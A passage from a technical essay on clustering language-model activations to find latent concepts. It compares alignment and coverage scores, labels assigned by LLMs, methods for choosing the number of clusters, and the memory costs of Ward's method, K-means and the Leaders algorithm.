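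Sajjad and colleagues found that many unmatched clusters in seven models combine categories, such as place names and the adjectives derived from them. They could describe most unmatched clusters with a combination of three categories. But allowing combinations makes a match much easier, because the 48 part-of-speech tags alone give 17,296 possible sets of three.

Matches can also mislead. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters matching a casing category consisted of named entities. "Capitalised words" correctly describes such a cluster, but the model may have grouped the words because they are names. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because in both studies classifiers built on BERT assigned the part-of-speech, semantic, chunk and CCG tags. If a classifier mislabels words because BERT places two kinds of word close together, the clusters may well repeat the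 error, making the match look better than it is.

Across all categories and layers, the share of matching clusters ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a multilingual model, with BERT at 47.2%. XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks, so a higher share does not mean a better model. The multilingual models split words into smaller pieces, and Sajjad and colleagues attribute many of these models' extra matches to words that share pieces.

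### Changes with depth and further training

Spelling-based clusters become less common towards the upper layers, except for those that match casing. These become more common, as one would expect if they are really matching names. The models differ most in their last layers, where BERT keeps many grammatical clusters while XLNet and multilingual BERT lose a large share of them.

Further training reduces the share of grammatical clusters most in the top layers, so the average across all layers understates the loss there. In the BERT model that Durrani and colleagues trained to judge sentiment, that average fell from 17.6% to 11.2% for clusters matching a part of speech. ALBERT changed more, with the share matching semantic tags falling from 27.3% to 5.3%.

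In the sentiment models, a cluster counted as positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive sentences. Such a cluster can include neutral words from enthusiastic reviews, because an upper-layer activation contains information about the whole sentence. An annotator who saw only the word list might therefore miss what the members share. Clusters specific to one class also appeared in models trained to detect hate speech, but not in models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this task depends on the relation between two sentences, which clusters of single words may not capture.

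Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the same approach to models trained on program code. In the last layer of one such model, CodeBERT, 328 of 350 clusters matched a syntactic tag at a threshold of 0.9, but they covered only 36 of the 72 possible tags. After CodeBERT was trained to recognise programming languages, 295 clusters matched, covering 21 tags, and coverage dropped from 50% to 12.7%. Much of that drop occurred because the list of possible tags now included six languages and had grown to about 165.

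Sharma and colleagues also checked whether clusters stay similar after edits that don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of members two clusters share divided by the number of distinct members across both. It averaged 0.71, which for clusters of equal size means that about 83% of the members stay the same. Reordering statements changed the clusters more, giving a similarity of about 0.53. Stable clusters are less likely to be noise, but they can still lack a clear meaning.

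### Labels from language models

Matching clusters to known categories cannot produce a name for a new concept. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT instead of human annotators to name the clusters. Human judges found 90.7% of the labels acceptable and 75.1% of those accurate, so about 68% of all labels were both. The judges' agreement on accuracy was only fair, which makes the 75.1% figure less certain than the 90.7% figure.

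ChatGPT's labels tended to describe meaning even where spelling or grammar might explain the cluster. ChatGPT also named most of the clusters that the annotators had found uninterpretable. It may have recognised obscure names and technical terms that they did not know, or it may produce a plausible theme for almost any list of words. If the second explanation is right, a label from ChatGPT is poor evidence that a cluster is coherent.

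Yu and colleagues give a language model a sentence and the words or sentences of its cluster. They ask the model whether there is any common relation, then ask for a concise summary of the most prominent one. The prompt doesn't include "no relation" as an acceptable answer, which may lead the model to supply a theme even when the cluster has none.

Sharma and colleagues first had undergraduates with Java experience label 500 clusters, and then used GPT-4o. Their early prompts left out the lines of code around each token, so GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" symbols as opening brackets, although the symbols marked a constraint on data types. The researchers then added context, worked examples and notes on common confusions. With the new prompts, 95.8% of the labels were acceptable. GPT-4o's semantic tags were better than the human ones in 83.2% of cases, but its syntactic labels were better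 in only 38.4%.

The main text attributes these ratings to "human annotators", but the appendix describes a single expert who already knew the list of tags. Agreement can't be measured with one rater, and the BERT study suggests that individuals differ considerably on such questions. The expert also judged whether the new prompt had made a previously unacceptable label acceptable, instead of rating each label afresh. In the comparison questions, the expert was told which label came from GPT-4o. The 95.8% is therefore weaker evidence than the lower figures from Mousi and colleagues.

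A fluent label may still mean little to people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tagged a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts, and includes a human study to check that the concepts are "human-meaningful rather than merely LLM-fluent". These concepts come from text rather than clusters of activations, but cluster labels need the same check. One way to test a label would be to show it to people and ask them to pick the cluster's words out of a mixed list, with no other information about the cluster. A label such as "various entities" may sound acceptable but would fail this test.

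### From a name to a claim about the model

People are good at finding patterns, and the guidelines for annotating BERT's clusters are lenient. A group of two-digit numbers counts as meaningful, for example. Mixing in groups of randomly chosen words would show how often annotators accept meaningless ones. Dalvi and colleagues describe no such control, so the rate of false acceptances is unknown.

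The effect on the 87.1% is easy to estimate. Suppose annotators accept every coherent cluster and also a share $r$ of the incoherent ones. The true share of coherent clusters is then

$$c = \frac{0.871 - r}{1 - r}$$

If annotators accept 10% of incoherent clusters, $c$ is about 86%. If they accept half, $c$ is about 74%, so most clusters would still be coherent. The annotators did reject 36 clusters.

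Purely random groups would be too easy a control, however. The sample contains many names, and an annotator could truthfully label a random handful of them "proper nouns". The control groups should have the same mix of capitalisation and parts of speech as the real clusters, to test whether the clusters capture anything finer. Language models could also act as annotators in this test, labelling thousands of control groups at little cost.

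Even if people can name what a cluster's members share, the model may not use that property, just as it may not use a property that a probe detects. Dalvi and colleagues' definition of a concept does not require the model to use the concept, and a 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, adopts that definition.

One also can't predict a model's behaviour by counting its clusters. Durrani and colleagues found mostly negative clusters in the last two layers of the BERT sentiment model, whereas positive ones were more common in ALBERT. Yet both models predicted negative sentiment for most of the 37,000 sentences tested, BERT for 69.5% and ALBERT for 64.4%.

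To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the prediction. Durrani and colleagues put single words from strongly negative last-layer clusters in front of sentences that BERT had judged positive, and flipped the prediction in 43.4% of cases. This is evidence that the words affect the output, but a word like "awful" would probably do so whether or not it belonged to a cluster, so the experiment doesn't isolate the concept's contribution.

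## Too few clusters or too many

In both K-means and Ward's method, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, $K$. Too small a $K$ causes under-clustering, where one cluster blends several concepts, and too large a $K$ causes over-clustering, where one concept is spread across several clusters.

Dalvi and colleagues took many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens as a sign of under-clustering, and many clusters with fewer than five distinct words as a sign of over-clustering. They settled on $K$ = 1,000 clusters by trial and error.

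These two signs seem to rule out mainly extreme values of $K$. With about 210,000 tokens, the average cluster exceeds 1,000 tokens only if $K$ is below 210. On a literal reading of the filter, the sample has at least 21,000 different words, so the average cluster still contains at least five of them at $K$ = 4,200. Individual clusters can be far from these averages.

### Two failures with the same F1 score

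Suppose every concept has 300 tokens, and consider how well a cluster detects one of them. Precision is the share of the cluster's tokens that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's tokens that are in the cluster. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A cluster that holds six whole concepts has 1,800 tokens. If instead one concept splits evenly over six pure clusters, each has 50 tokens.

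| Cluster | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of six concepts | 300/1,800 = 1/6 | 300/300 = 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| One of six pure fragments | 50/50 = 1 | 50/300 = 1/6 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

With $s$ concepts in a cluster, or $s$ fragments of a concept, the score is $2/(s+1)$ either way.

A person reading the clusters is more likely to notice a blend of six concepts than one concept split into six fragments. The blend is hard to name, whereas a reader can easily name one fragment without realizing that five other clusters deserve the same name. The two failures also distort later tests in different ways. A researcher who removes one fragment from the model's activations leaves the other five in place, and may wrongly conclude that the model does not need the concept. Removing the blend may change the prediction, but the researcher can't tell which of the six concepts was responsible.

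### Why alignment and coverage do not penalise splitting

At a threshold of 95%, the blend in the example matches no category, because no concept makes up more than 17% of it, but all six fragments do match one. If these seven clusters are the only ones, alignment is 6/7, or 86%, even though only one of the seven concepts has any cluster to itself. Coverage does reflect the blend, at 1/7, or 14%.

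If a clustering splits each of the seven concepts into six fragments, all 42 clusters match and all seven categories have a match, so alignment and coverage are both 100%. The correct solution, with one cluster per concept, gets the same scores.

Coverage can't penalise splitting under any circumstances. Suppose a cluster $C$ matches a category $H$, and a larger $K$ splits $C$ into pieces $C_1, \dots, C_s$. The share of $C$ that belongs to $H$ is an average of the pieces' shares, weighted by size:

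$$\frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|} = \sum_{j=1}^{s} \frac{|C_j|}{|C|} \cdot \frac{|C_j \cap H|}{|C_j|}$$

An average is never higher than its highest term, so some piece has at least as large a share of $H$ as $C$ had. That piece also matches $H$, so $H$ remains covered. Splitting can therefore raise coverage but never lower it.

Splitting clusters usually raises alignment too. If $t$ of $m$ clusters match and one pure cluster splits into $s$ pieces, alignment goes from $t/m$ to $(t+s-1)/(m+s-1)$, which is at least as high. Alignment can fall when the stray tokens of an almost pure cluster end up together in one piece.

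Hawasly and colleagues require more than five word types per cluster, which excludes some fragments but not others. Suppose the 300 tokens are 30 words with 10 occurrences each. If the six fragments divide the concept by word, each contains only five words and none counts. If they divide it by context, each can contain all 30 words, in which case all six count. In principle, a concept of 300 tokens could split into 50 clusters of six different words and still score perfectly, even though each cluster would have a recall of 2% and an F1 of 0.04. The minimum also excludes real concepts that have few words, such as the four seasons, no matter how many tokens they have.

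One could score each category by the F1 of its best cluster, or count how many clusters it is split across. But some splits are useful and shouldn't be penalised. Hawasly and colleagues point out that a class like adverbs may properly divide into adverbs of time, manner and place. BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money would also look like fragments of the category "numbers", though they are among the more interesting things the method has found. A score would need categories as fine as the clusters to distinguish useful splits from pointless ones.

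### The values in use

Later studies chose smaller numbers than the BERT study, often for larger samples.

| Study | $K$ | Tokens clustered | Average cluster | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | 1,000 | about 210,000 | 210 | Avoids many very large and many very small clusters |
| Hawasly and colleagues | 600 | 222,000 to 923,000 | 370 to 1,540 | Within a range of 600 to 1,000 that they credit to the BERT study |
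| Yu and colleagues | 400 or 600 | varies by task | varies | Tuned for each dataset |
| Sharma and colleagues | 350 | about 310,000 | 890 | Set by trial, after a search for an elbow failed |

Yu and colleagues use 600 clusters for parts of speech and toxic comments, and 400 for film reviews and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They adjust the number of clusters, $K$, to the dataset but not to the model, and the same $K$ can give very different clusters in two models. For one input, the relevant cluster in XLM-R was large and mixed, with many words related to finance and economics, while in RoBERTa it was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement. Both models were trained for the task on the same data and predicted correctly. $K$ fixes the average cluster size, but the size of a particular cluster depends on how the nearby activations are distributed.

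Sharma and colleagues found that very frequent code tokens, such as semicolons and braces, tended to form large, uninformative clusters. Before clustering, they dropped tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, and afterwards they discarded any cluster of more than 15,000 tokens, about 17 times the average size. This removes blended clusters from the inventory, along with any concepts inside them.

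They also found what they call compositional clusters, which mix control flow, error handling and the use of identifiers. They think these may capture higher-order abstractions that the model has learned. That is possible, but too small a $K$ also produces mixed clusters. Clustering the same activations with a larger $K$ would help to decide between the two explanations. If a mixed cluster splits into clusters with one concept each, the mixture probably came from the choice of $K$.

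### The elbow and the silhouette

Statisticians have standard methods for choosing $K$ from the data. The elbow method uses $J(K)$, the lowest sum of squared distances to the centroids that the algorithm finds with $K$ clusters. This total falls as $K$ grows and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster, so minimising it is no use. Instead, the researcher plots $J(K)$ and looks for a bend, after which additional clusters bring little improvement. One way to make this exact is to choose the $K$ with the largest value of

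$$\big[J(K-1) - J(K)\big] - \big[J(K) - J(K+1)\big]$$

The silhouette method compares each vector's own cluster with the next-best one. For vector $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The value is near 1 if the vector clearly belongs in its cluster, near 0 if it lies between two clusters, and negative if it fits another cluster better. A vector alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The researcher picks the $K$ with the highest average value.

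Take again the points 0, 1, 4, 5 and 10, with the best clustering for each $K$:

| $K$ | $J(K)$ | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | undefined |
| 2 | 17 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The silhouette method gives $K$ = 3, with clusters {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {10}. The elbow formula gives 45 − 16 = 29 at $K$ = 2 and 16 − 0.5 = 15.5 at $K$ = 3, so it selects $K$ = 2. A person looking at the plot might still prefer 3, since the third cluster removes 94% of the remaining error. The same curve can reasonably be read two ways even for five points on a line, so it's not surprising that the elbow method struggles with hundreds of thousands of activations.

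Dalvi and colleagues tried both methods and report only that the results were unreliable. Sharma and colleagues considered the elbow method but found no clear bend across the layers of their model. I think the most likely explanation in both cases is nesting.

Concepts contain narrower concepts, as "rock bands" contains "American rock bands", so each increase in $K$ reveals another real distinction, and we should not expect the curve to bend at any particular value. The average silhouette also stays low whatever $K$ is when clusters' nearest neighbours are sibling concepts, because $a_i$ and $b_i$ are then almost equal.

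A smooth curve can also appear to have an elbow. Suppose $J(K)$ is proportional to $1/K$, so that doubling $K$ always halves the total and no value of $K$ is special. A common rule places the elbow where the curve lies farthest below a straight line between its two ends. If the plot runs from 1 to $K_{\max}$, this point is at $K = \sqrt{K_{\max}}$. The elbow is at 10 if the plot stops at 100 and at 100 if it stops at 10,000, so its position depends only on where the plot ends.

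In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used an elbow curve to choose 1,000 clusters for token activations and 50 for vectors that represent a whole text or image. They list the same two round numbers for all their models, so the curve probably gave them only an order of magnitude. A rough choice is enough for their purpose, because for each labelled concept they keep only the cluster with the highest F1 on validation data. Surplus clusters therefore do no harm, although they would in an inventory meant for people to read.

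### Cutting a tree at several levels

Ward's method produces a tree of clusters, so a researcher need not commit to one $K$. Dalvi and colleagues used the tree to ask annotators whether a cluster would still form a meaningful group if combined with its sibling. The annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%). For instance, a cluster of American rock bands can combine with a cluster of British ones to give rock bands in general.

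Three quarters of the clusters could have been larger, but the smaller clusters were usually meaningful too, so the result is better evidence that several levels of the tree make sense than that there were too many clusters. The result may also be partly due to how broad labels can be, since any two clusters of personal names can be combined into "names", whether or not they are siblings. Pairing each cluster with a random partner of the same word class would show how much of the 75.9% comes from the tree.

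With a tree of clusters, the researcher chooses a set of levels instead of one $K$, or a separate stopping point for each branch. Annotators could choose these stopping points by merging sibling clusters as long as the merged cluster still has a specific name, but this would take far more labour than cutting the whole tree at one level.

Recursive splitting builds the tree from the top down. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a decoder-only model, K-means first divided a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two then produced 2,048. One of the 64 clusters contained nouns. Its first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones, and the second produced clusters of objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs divided less sensibly, with forms of "to be" on both sides. Several of the smallest clusters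 contained only the word "in", used after a verb, in medical text, or at the start of a sentence.

Here the number of rounds and the 64 initial clusters take the place of $K$. Every branch goes through the same number of rounds, so each of the 64 clusters ends up in 32 pieces even if it had no internal structure. This may have caused the mixed-up verbs.

The experiment tested coherence by giving a language model 20 snippets of text from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, and asking it to identify the set from the single cluster. The model was right about 97% of the time, and almost as often with 64 clusters as with 2,048. However, the snippets were the 20 best examples of each cluster, which at 64 clusters means roughly the 0.01% of members closest to the centroid. A cluster with a coherent core and a thoroughly mixed periphery would pass, so the test is a poor way to detect under-clustering.

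### A distance in place of a number

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, lets the number of clusters follow from a distance. Her method subtracts a fixed centre from each activation, scales it to length 1, and processes the activations one at a time or in batches:

1. Find the nearest exemplar, an earlier activation that stands for a region.
2. If it is within the threshold distance, add the new activation to that region.
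3. Otherwise, make the new activation the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a whole batch has produced no new exemplars.

The researcher sets the threshold as a percentile $p$ of the distances between pairs of activations in a sample. At $p$ = 1, about 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold. Exemplars never move, unlike centroids. In Rumbelow's trials, centroids computed as moving averages often drifted towards the overall mean and produced huge regions that absorbed most of the data.

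She tested regions from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, on a benchmark of 500 concepts. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated 72 texts containing it from 72 that did not, and tested that region on 72 new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| $p$ | Regions | Score using the region's average | Score using its exemplar |
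|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The number of regions rises 83-fold, but the score changes little and does not rise steadily. Having more regions helps because there are more candidates to choose from. Over-clustering does little harm on this benchmark because a text's score depends on its similarity to the region's average or exemplar, not on whether its tokens belong to the region. The average of one fragment can therefore detect tokens from neighbouring fragments of the same concept. The benchmark fairly tests whether some region points towards a concept, but it doesn't show that any region contains the whole concept.

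A percentile is easier to reuse across layers and models than a distance, but, as Rumbelow warns, the same percentile does not guarantee the same number of regions or equally fine-grained meanings. At $p$ = 1, layer 12 of the base model yields 20,295 regions, while layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model yields 5,796.

The result also depends on the order of the data. With a threshold of 4.5, the points 0, 1, 4, 5 and 10 form three regions when processed in that order. The first point, 0, becomes an exemplar and absorbs 1 and 4. Then 5 is too far from 0, and 10 is too far from both 0 and 5, so each starts a new region. If 4 comes first, it absorbs 0, 1 and 5, and only 10 starts a second region.

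To measure this effect, Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders and paired up their regions. She also proposed a statistic that predicts which regions will reappear:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\!\left(|C_i|\, c_i^2\right)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of members and $c_i$ measures how closely they agree in direction, with 1 for perfect agreement. The average cosine similarity between paired regions was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest $D_i$ and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. Researchers can therefore use $D_i$ to set aside the least stable regions without building a second dictionary, though even the regions with the highest $D_i$ shift noticeably.

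### Density, and tokens without a cluster

All the methods so far put every token in some cluster. Density-based methods find crowded areas and can leave the tokens between them unassigned. The DBSCAN algorithm needs a fixed density threshold, as *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025) explains, whereas its successor HDBSCAN can find clusters of different densities. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) describes how HDBSCAN does this.

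The algorithm first computes a core distance $c_i$ for each point, the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded areas. It then replaces the distance between two points with

$$d_{\text{reach}}(i, j) = \max\big(c_i,\; c_j,\; d(i, j)\big)$$

so that isolated points move further away from everything else. Next, it links all the points by the shortest possible network and removes the links from longest to shortest. The network breaks into groups, and any group below a minimum size counts as noise. Finally, the algorithm keeps the groups that survive over the widest range of densities. With density $\lambda$ defined as 1 divided by distance, the stability of a group is

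$$S(C) = \sum_{i \in C} \big(\lambda_i - \lambda_{\text{birth}}\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the density at which the group appears and $\lambda_i$ the density at which point $i$ leaves it.

With $m$ = 1 and a minimum cluster size of 2, point 10 drops out of the five-point group when the distance falls below 5. Below 3, the other four points separate into {0, 1} and {4, 5}, and below 1 these pairs break up too. Each pair has a stability of 2 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 1.33, or 2.67 together. The original group, counted from zero density, has a stability of 1/5 + 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.53. HDBSCAN therefore keeps the two pairs and leaves 10 unassigned, whereas Ward's method with $K$ = 2 put the outlier in its own cluster and had to merge the pairs.

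*DUNE* (2026) uses HDBSCAN to separate the different concepts that activate a single unit of an image model, partly because HDBSCAN needs no $K$. The minimum cluster size still influences the number of clusters, as *ClusTop* (2023) notes about topics in text, and the researcher must also choose $m$. In effect, the researcher decides how many tokens a concept must have rather than how many concepts there are, and this is often easier.

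Density is difficult to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, so researchers commonly compress the vectors first. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) does this for image models, then gives each activation a graded membership in several clusters. For language models, compression would cause the information loss that Sajjad and colleagues wanted to avoid. Unassigned tokens are another problem for anyone who wants to explain predictions, because an important word may have no cluster. They also make alignment scores harder to compare, since leaving out difficult tokens can raise the score. The share of unassigned tokens should therefore appear next to the score.

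### Whether a right number exists

A model may not store a fixed list of separate concepts, in which case there may be no true $K$ for the methods above to estimate. An example from Rumbelow suggests why. Suppose the activation of a colour word depends strongly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence, and least on the word's grammatical role. Coarse clusters then contain one colour each, with French and English words together. Finer clusters separate the languages, and still finer ones separate the grammatical roles.

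With 10 colours, 2 languages and 3 roles, there are 10 clusters when tokens are separated by colour alone, 20 when they are also separated by language, and 60 when they are also separated by role. The model needs to distinguish only 15 properties, yet no value of $K$ produces a cluster for "French" that spans all the colours. Setting $K$ to 15 would divide some colours by language and leave others whole. Overlapping concepts can't all have their own clusters if each token belongs to only one. Sparse autoencoders allow several features per token, but they can also split a feature when the dictionary grows.

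It is also hard to say when a concept is split by mistake. Happiness might appear in one cluster with sunny weather and in another with good food. This could be over-clustering, or the model might represent the two kinds differently, in which case merging them would make the result tidier but less accurate. To tell which, one would have to test whether the two clusters have the same effect on predictions, because distances alone aren't enough.

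The best $K$ depends on what the researcher wants to know. A few dozen clusters may be enough to check whether a layer separates broad word classes. Finding out whether BERT associates certain names with a region requires clusters fine enough to separate those names from others. A cluster used to explain a prediction must be narrow enough to be informative but large enough for a reader to see what its members share. A finding that appears at only one value of $K$ is suspect, and researchers can check for this with little extra computation by cutting the same tree at several levels.

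### Corpus size and rare concepts

A sensible limit on cluster size would have to grow with the corpus, because more examples of the same concepts make clusters larger without making them less pure. When Hawasly and colleagues increased their data for part-of-speech tagging from 245,000 to 906,000 tokens and kept $K$ at 600, the average cluster grew from about 410 to 1,510 tokens. That exceeds the BERT study's limit of 1,000 tokens per cluster, which would make it under-clustering. Yet in the last layer of the BERT model they had trained for this task, alignment under K-means rose from 60.2% to 68.3% and coverage from 60.0% to 75.5%. Part of the gain in coverage may come from the minimum number of word types, because a rare part of speech can't count until at least six different words in the text belong to it.

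Rare concepts are at a disadvantage under both K-means and Ward's method, and the merging cost $\Delta$ shows by how much. Take a rare concept with 20 tokens whose centroid is a distance $d$ from that of a large neighbouring cluster. Merging the two adds about $20d^2$ to the sum of squares. Now take a common concept with 2,000 tokens, in two halves whose centroids are a distance $e$ apart. Merging the halves adds

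$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{2{,}000}\, e^2 = 500e^2$$

With one cluster to spare, keeping the rare concept separate gives the lower total only if $20d^2 > 500e^2$, or $d > 5e$. The rare concept has to be more than five times as far from its neighbour as the two halves of the common concept are from each other. So a single clustering can split common concepts while merging rare ones with others. Raising $K$ eventually helps the rare concepts, but it splits many common ones first.

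Capping the occurrences of each word, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces this imbalance because it stops a few frequent words from taking up many clusters. But no choice of $K$ can recover a concept whose words were too rare to pass the frequency filter.

A distance threshold treats rare and common concepts more evenly, because a single distant activation is enough to start a region. The number of regions then depends on the data instead of being set in advance. Rumbelow tested three kinds of text at layers 4, 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using one threshold per layer for all three. Chat produced 58, 73 and 89 regions at those layers, mathematics 50, 62 and 54, and computer code 44, 42 and 42. She cautions that these numbers may reflect how many regions the model uses at that threshold rather than how complex the material is.

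Even this method can miss rare concepts, because it stops after one batch without a new region. For her general-purpose dictionaries, a batch has 16,384 activations. If a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the chance that a batch contains no example of it is $(1 - 0.00001)^{16{,}384}$, or about 85%. Adding text in which the concept is more common will probably help more than further adjusting $K$ or the threshold when looking for a particular rare concept.

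## Clustering more text: memory, time and quality

More text helps with rare concepts, but Ward's method can't handle much of it. Dalvi and colleagues put its memory use at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. The vectors themselves take up only about 0.6 GB of this if they are BERT activations, each made up of 768 four-byte numbers.

### Where the memory goes

At each step, Ward's method merges the pair of clusters with the lowest merging cost $\Delta$. At the start every vector is its own cluster, so $N$ vectors form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or about 20 billion for 200,000 vectors. Standard programs compute all these costs once and keep them in memory. After merging $A$ and $B$, they get the cost of merging the result with a third cluster $C$ from three costs they have already stored:

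$$\Delta(A \cup B, C) = \frac{(n_a + n_c)\,\Delta(A, C) + (n_b + n_c)\,\Delta(B, C) - n_c\,\Delta(A, B)}{n_a + n_b + n_c}$$

For the points 0, 1 and 4, the stored merge values are 0.5 for 0 with 1, 8 for 0 with 4, and 4.5 for 1 with 4. After 0 and 1 merge, the value for merging that pair with 4 is (2 × 8 + 2 × 4.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 8.2. The program calculates each new value from the stored ones, so it never has to go back to the vectors.

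Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. Clustering all 5 million tokens in the BERT study would therefore have needed about 250,000 GB of memory, 625 times as much as clustering 200,000 tokens.

The quadratic memory comes from storing the costs, not from Ward's criterion. Since $\Delta$ depends only on the sizes and centroids of two clusters, a program could store those and recompute the costs when needed. Memory would then grow linearly with the amount of text, but the number of comparisons would still grow quadratically. Dalvi and colleagues mention another option, measuring the distance between two clusters by their closest members or by the average over all pairs, but point out that these alternatives make their own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in it.

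A small sample can miss a concept, and the resulting clusters won't show that it is missing. To run Ward's method within 500 GB of memory, Hawasly and colleagues had to cut one dataset from 906,000 tokens to 245,000, or 27%. They also required more than five word types per concept. If a concept consists of ten words that each occur once in the full data, the chance that at least six of them appear in a random 27% sample is only about 3%.

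Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to their clusters, but it does not solve this problem because it cannot find new concepts.

### The Leaders algorithm

Hawasly and colleagues tested two ways of clustering more text. One was K-means. The other was the Leaders algorithm, which shrinks the data until Ward's method can handle it:

1. Go through the vectors once, in any order.
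2. If a vector lies within a distance $\tau$ of an existing leader, make it a follower of that leader. Otherwise, make it a new leader.
3. After the pass, replace each leader and its followers with their centroid.
4. Cluster the centroids with Ward's method.

With $\tau$ = 1.5, the points 0, 1, 4, 5 and 10 become the centroids 0.5, 4.5 and 10, so Ward's method has three pairs to compare instead of ten. The first two steps resemble Rumbelow's exemplar method, and here too the result depends on the order of the data.

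The threshold $\tau$ determines how many centroids remain. Hawasly and colleagues used binary search to find a value that left between 220,000 and 250,000. Comparing every vector with every leader could take time proportional to $N^2$, so they used a program that finds approximate nearest neighbours.

The compression can also change which groups Ward's method merges. Merging two groups of 100 tokens normally increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 50 times the squared distance between their centroids, but by only half the squared distance if each centroid counts as a single point. Hawasly and colleagues describe no weighting by group size. Without that weighting, frequent words have less influence on the clusters, which might make rare concepts easier to find.

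### Three algorithms on the same models

Since nobody knows the correct clusters, Hawasly and colleagues trained BERT to label words and used the labels as an approximate answer key. The three sets of labels were parts of speech, CCG tags and semantic tags. Training for such a task reorganises the upper layers around its labels, so a good algorithm should recover many of them there. The results for the last layer, with 600 clusters, were:

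| Labels | Algorithm | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| | K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| | Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| | K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| CCG tags | Ward | 222,000 | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| | K-means | 222,000 | 70.5% | 23.6% |
| | Leaders | 923,000 | 73.5% | 25.5% |
| | K-means | 923,000 | 76.8% | 25.9% |
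| Semantic tags | Ward | 223,000 | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| | K-means | 223,000 | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| | Leaders | 797,000 | 58.2% | 61.2% |
| | K-means | 797,000 | 68.0% | 67.2% |

On the smaller datasets, Leaders gives the same result as Ward's method because there is nothing to shrink.

For parts of speech, switching from Ward's method to K-means on the same data raised alignment by 12.4 percentage points and left coverage unchanged. Using all the data then raised alignment by another 8.1 points and coverage by 15.5. The coverage figures are consistent with a list of 45 tags, in which case the extra text raised the number covered from 27 to 34. For semantic tags, however, K-means improved coverage by 9 points before any text was added.

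For CCG tags, however, Leaders had higher alignment than K-means in layer 10 (79.0% against 75.2%) and layer 11 (78.3% against 75.3%). Hawasly and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical algorithm suits these tags because they are built hierarchically from simpler ones. But the differences are small, and each algorithm had higher coverage in one of the two layers.

In RoBERTa, K-means on the full part-of-speech data reached 56.8% alignment and 77.8% coverage, compared with 51.7% and 64.4% for Leaders. In XLM-R, the two methods were practically equal. Ward's method on the smaller sample had the lowest alignment in both models.

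K-means may do better on this test than in other uses. BERT's output layer for such a task separates labels with flat boundaries, so training pushes the activations into regions that K-means can recover, since its clusters also have flat boundaries. Dalvi and colleagues found irregular, non-spherical clusters in a BERT model that had no such training. The scoring may also put Ward's method at a disadvantage, because Ward's method produces more small clusters. A cluster with five or fewer word types can't match a label, but it still counts toward the total in the published formula.

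### Processor time and memory

The costs for part-of-speech data, averaged over the top three layers, were:

| Algorithm | Tokens | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 9.0 hours | 13.6 GB |

On one dataset, K-means clustered 3.7 times as many tokens as Ward's method with 3% of the memory. On the other two, it needed 13.0 and 16.2 GB, while Ward's method needed more than 370 GB for smaller samples. The time for Leaders excludes the search for $\tau$, so its total time was longer.

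K-means saves much less time than memory. One iteration compares 906,000 vectors with 600 centroids, or about 540 million comparisons. The 245,000 vectors in Ward's method form 30 billion pairs, which is as many comparisons as about 55 iterations of K-means. K-means may need many iterations to converge, and Hawasly and colleagues restarted it ten times. But it only has to store the vectors, the centroids and the distances between them, so its memory use doubles when the text doubles.

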